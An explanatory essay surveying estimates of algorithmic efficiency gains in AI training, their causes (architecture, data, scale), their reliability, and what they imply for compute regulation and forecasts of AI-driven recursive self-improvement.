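*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for which Grace wrote her survey. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and fits a line to the ones that reached a given capability with less computing than any model before them. On this measure, the computing needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

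Catching up is easier than reaching a capability first. The leader often trains wastefully, while its rivals already know that the goal is achievable and may train on a larger model's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so the apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency is overstated.

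Trend lines fitted to a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

In the online discussion *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a critic called the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. The critic also objected that newer models are more likely to have reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. The post's author replied that reasoning training is itself algorithmic progress. That is fair for training compute, but these models use more compute for every answer, which offsets some of the saving in training.

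Forecasters need different estimates for different questions. The catch-up rate helps predict how soon a smaller company could copy today's best model, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best models will improve.

### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

These estimates don't show which methods produced the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out by training small Transformers with one modern component at a time replaced by an older one, and measuring how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. Loss is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

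They tested five kinds of component:

- the formula that each unit applies to its input
- the way the network represents word order
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer within a workable range
- the schedule for the size of weight adjustments during training
- the optimiser, the rule that calculates those adjustments

Changes to normalisation and the optimiser saved the most compute, but each cut it by less than a factor of two. The overall comparison started from an LSTM (long short-term memory), the recurrent network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold saving. The measured saving was 7.9-fold, so the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

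Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for three other improvements from the literature. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text, contribute a factor of about 2. Better data contributes a factor of up to 3, and better ways of cutting text into pieces contribute about 1.6. All the improvements combined, including those above, come to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

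Part of the answer may be that some methods help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and fitted the equation

loss − 1.9 = A × F^(−α)

where 1.9 is the loss that no model could eliminate and F is again training compute. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. To match a Transformer trained with F operations, an LSTM therefore needs an amount proportional to F^(0.093/0.067), or about F^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as F^0.39, so it increases about 2.4-fold each time training compute grows tenfold.

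In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolation gives an advantage of about 77-fold for 2017 training runs. Epoch AI's earlier essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* estimated the Transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

The other change that depends on scale is in how developers divide training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase, and they trained a model called Chinchilla this way. The two rules give similar results for the small models that Kaplan's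 team tested, but they diverge as training runs grow.

Extrapolated to the typical notable model of 2023, the gains since the LSTM divide as follows.

| Change | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of model and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | |

This leaves a gap of a factor of only 6.5 between the reconstructed gain and the original 22,000. But the estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. The training runs of 2023 used roughly 100,000 times as much computing. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning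 to tune large Transformers, and similar effort might make large LSTMs perform better. The calculation of the rebalancing figure assumes that developers followed each rule while it was current, which nobody has confirmed.

The division of credit is more reliable than the total, because the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues vary the exponents. Speech recognition research also provides some support. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that acoustic models built on Transformers improved faster with scale than those built on LSTMs. Baidu's earlier speech experiments had found no such difference between architectures, but they didn't include Transformers.

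If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a university laboratory that trains small models may have benefited more from better chips than from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress may have been only 20-fold over the whole period for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, while Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, gives 32-fold in a decade.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. If a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without changing the method, its efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to grow by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two architectures widens with scale. A researcher using that baseline could report rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything. The advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold, so growth against that baseline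 is zero.

### Better data or better models

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explains most of what is called algorithmic progress. A forum post about the essay quotes his complaint that the term is a misleading name for whatever gains remain after accounting for computing power. According to Epoch AI's summary of his evidence, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often artificial text that targets the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Millidge does see algorithmic advances in the most recent models, such as a new form of attention from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also credits both new algorithms and data for the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for solving problems.

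Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim by pairing methods and text from different years. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published method of building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small language models on every combination of method and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The methods ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text ranged from pages that Reddit users had recommended to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection whose makers trained a classifier to select useful pages.

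Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient, so text contributed about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han also report that the two gains were mostly independent, since adding fixed effects for method and text explained 88% of the variation in scores. Their other figures suggest more overlap, because independent gains would multiply to 44, but changing both together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or only about 15 over six years.

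Gundlach and colleagues instead credit architecture with most of the gain, but the two sets of results are compatible if the Transformer brought the largest gain of the 2010s and better text brought most of the later gain in small models. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so they leave out the largest architectural change. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on one fixed collection of text, so their own experiments couldn't detect a gain from better data.

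It is less clear whether data matters as much in large models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one may do better with a bigger, messier collection. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but did harm with enough computing. Many improvements in methods also make no difference to small models but keep large ones from failing during training, a benefit that experiments on small models can't show. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older Reddit-based text on these benchmarks of everyday English.

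### Several causes in one number

The published rates range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year.

| Estimate | Fixed target and period | Yearly gain | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 16 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 | 9 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 8 |
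| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 11 |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks, leading models | 6 | 5 |
| MIRI | Benchmarks, models catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 |

Estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher than those based on loss because they include gains from data chosen for the tested skills and from training after the initial stage. Patel and Han's figure is an exception, probably because their models were small and had no such later training. Ho's essay estimates about tenfold a year, including later training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, efficiency would have risen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain such a gain, because the two models are not very different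 in design.

The estimates based on existing models can't separate algorithms from engineering, because the progress left after accounting for computing includes the effects of cleaner text, bug fixes and tuning as well as new architectures. Code optimisation such as FlashAttention lets a company carry out more operations per month on the same chips, so an analyst who counts operations will record a larger training run and credit most of the gain to computing.

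Measurements of training time include gains from more efficient code, which counts of operations miss, but they don't separate those gains from algorithmic ones. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. Contestants could change both the training method and how it used the processor, so the total combines algorithmic gains with code optimisation. Separating the two would require classifying each of the 82 improvements.

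### If computing stops growing

Forecasters have to decide whether algorithmic efficiency would keep growing without larger training runs. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. If training compute then stopped growing and efficiency growth didn't depend on it, effective compute would still grow threefold a year. But if the largest efficiency gains depend on scale, efficiency growth would slow too.

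Forethought calculates the difference using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Given the actual growth in computing, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain comes from switching to the Transformer, which can happen only once. Forethought adds that even this calculation may understate the role of scale, because it treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two, while two other studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grew with training compute.

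Growth in training compute could plausibly slow within a few years. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected this by about 2029, because investors would run out of money to add or chip factories would run out of capacity. It estimated that AI chips already took up about 15% of that capacity, which leaves room for only two or three more doublings before the industry must build new factories. AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth did.

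However, the past may be a poor guide to a world where computing power is fixed. If large training runs make new kinds of algorithm possible, researchers whose runs stop growing at a much larger size than today's may find many methods that nobody could have tested before. Forethought therefore thinks that scale dependence could either raise or lower a forecast.

Proposals to regulate AI depend on the same question. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency tripled every year regardless of scale, then after five years a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger today, and regulators would also have to restrict research. If most gains need larger runs, the limit would stay effective for longer without restrictions on research. In that case, a plan that let training runs grow while discouraging new algorithms would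 probably fail. Researchers would easily find better methods, because at large scale even a poor implementation of a good method can beat the old one.

### Research by AI

AI systems might also speed up the research that improves them, which could accelerate progress even with a fixed number of chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes two opposing forces: new ideas get harder to find, but each improvement makes the AI systems doing the research more capable.

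Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the balance in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Let e₁ be the direct effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the speed of further improvement, e₂ the effect of AI capability on that speed, and e₃ the effect of efficiency on capability. With human labour and computing held constant, progress accelerates by itself if

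e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

If the left side is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency makes it rise 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast in absolute terms. Because efficiency is then twice as high, its percentage growth falls by 13% with each doubling. If the left side is 1.2, percentage growth rises by 15% with each doubling.

Forecasts use estimates of algorithmic progress to calculate the return to research, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose effort triples every year. If efficiency also triples, the return is 1. If efficiency grows tenfold, the return is log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1. The choice between two published estimates can therefore double one of the factors that determine whether a forecast shows an acceleration or a slowdown. Ho notes that much of the research on this question used the threefold figure, which he now considers too low. But if larger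 training runs caused much of the measured gain, the same research overstated the contribution of human effort. After looking into the evidence, Ho thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he did before, but still possible.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models on a common scale of the kind Ho and colleagues developed. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated the actual effect since the arrival of coding agents at about 9%. They concluded that AI's effect on research was not yet strong enough but was growing. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.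 METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before doesn't establish whether progress is accelerating by itself, because the company's computing power was still growing.

An acceleration could also be temporary. If two stages of training each use half the resources and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most double efficiency, as in Brooks's arithmetic for programmers. Gains from code optimisation stop at the machine's peak speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a program faster, and less with designing new architectures, which would produce a temporary burst of progress.

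AI's independent contributions to such work look modest so far. METR gave six AI models the speedrun program as it stood in March 2026, and The Decoder reports that they added little. People had spent roughly 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but so far reaches only the low-hanging ones.

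Even very capable AI systems doing research would need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work that didn't directly train a released model. A company with fixed computing power could keep speeding up its research by running more of these AI systems if they could replace experiments with careful reasoning, but the extra systems would soon be waiting for processors if every idea needed a large test. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

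Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing in AI research. They used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, because a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

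Data could speed up AI research or slow it down. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, argues that if better text produced much of the past gain, AI researchers might repeat that success through small experiments, because they can filter a collection, train a small model on it and see whether the scores improve. But Patel and Han's experiment mostly covered ever better selections from the same web crawl, and that supply is finite. AI systems may also need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this and other shortages would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

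AI companies have the figures that would narrow these forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing in their laboratories, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. There are no public figures for how much computing the companies use to run AI systems as researchers.
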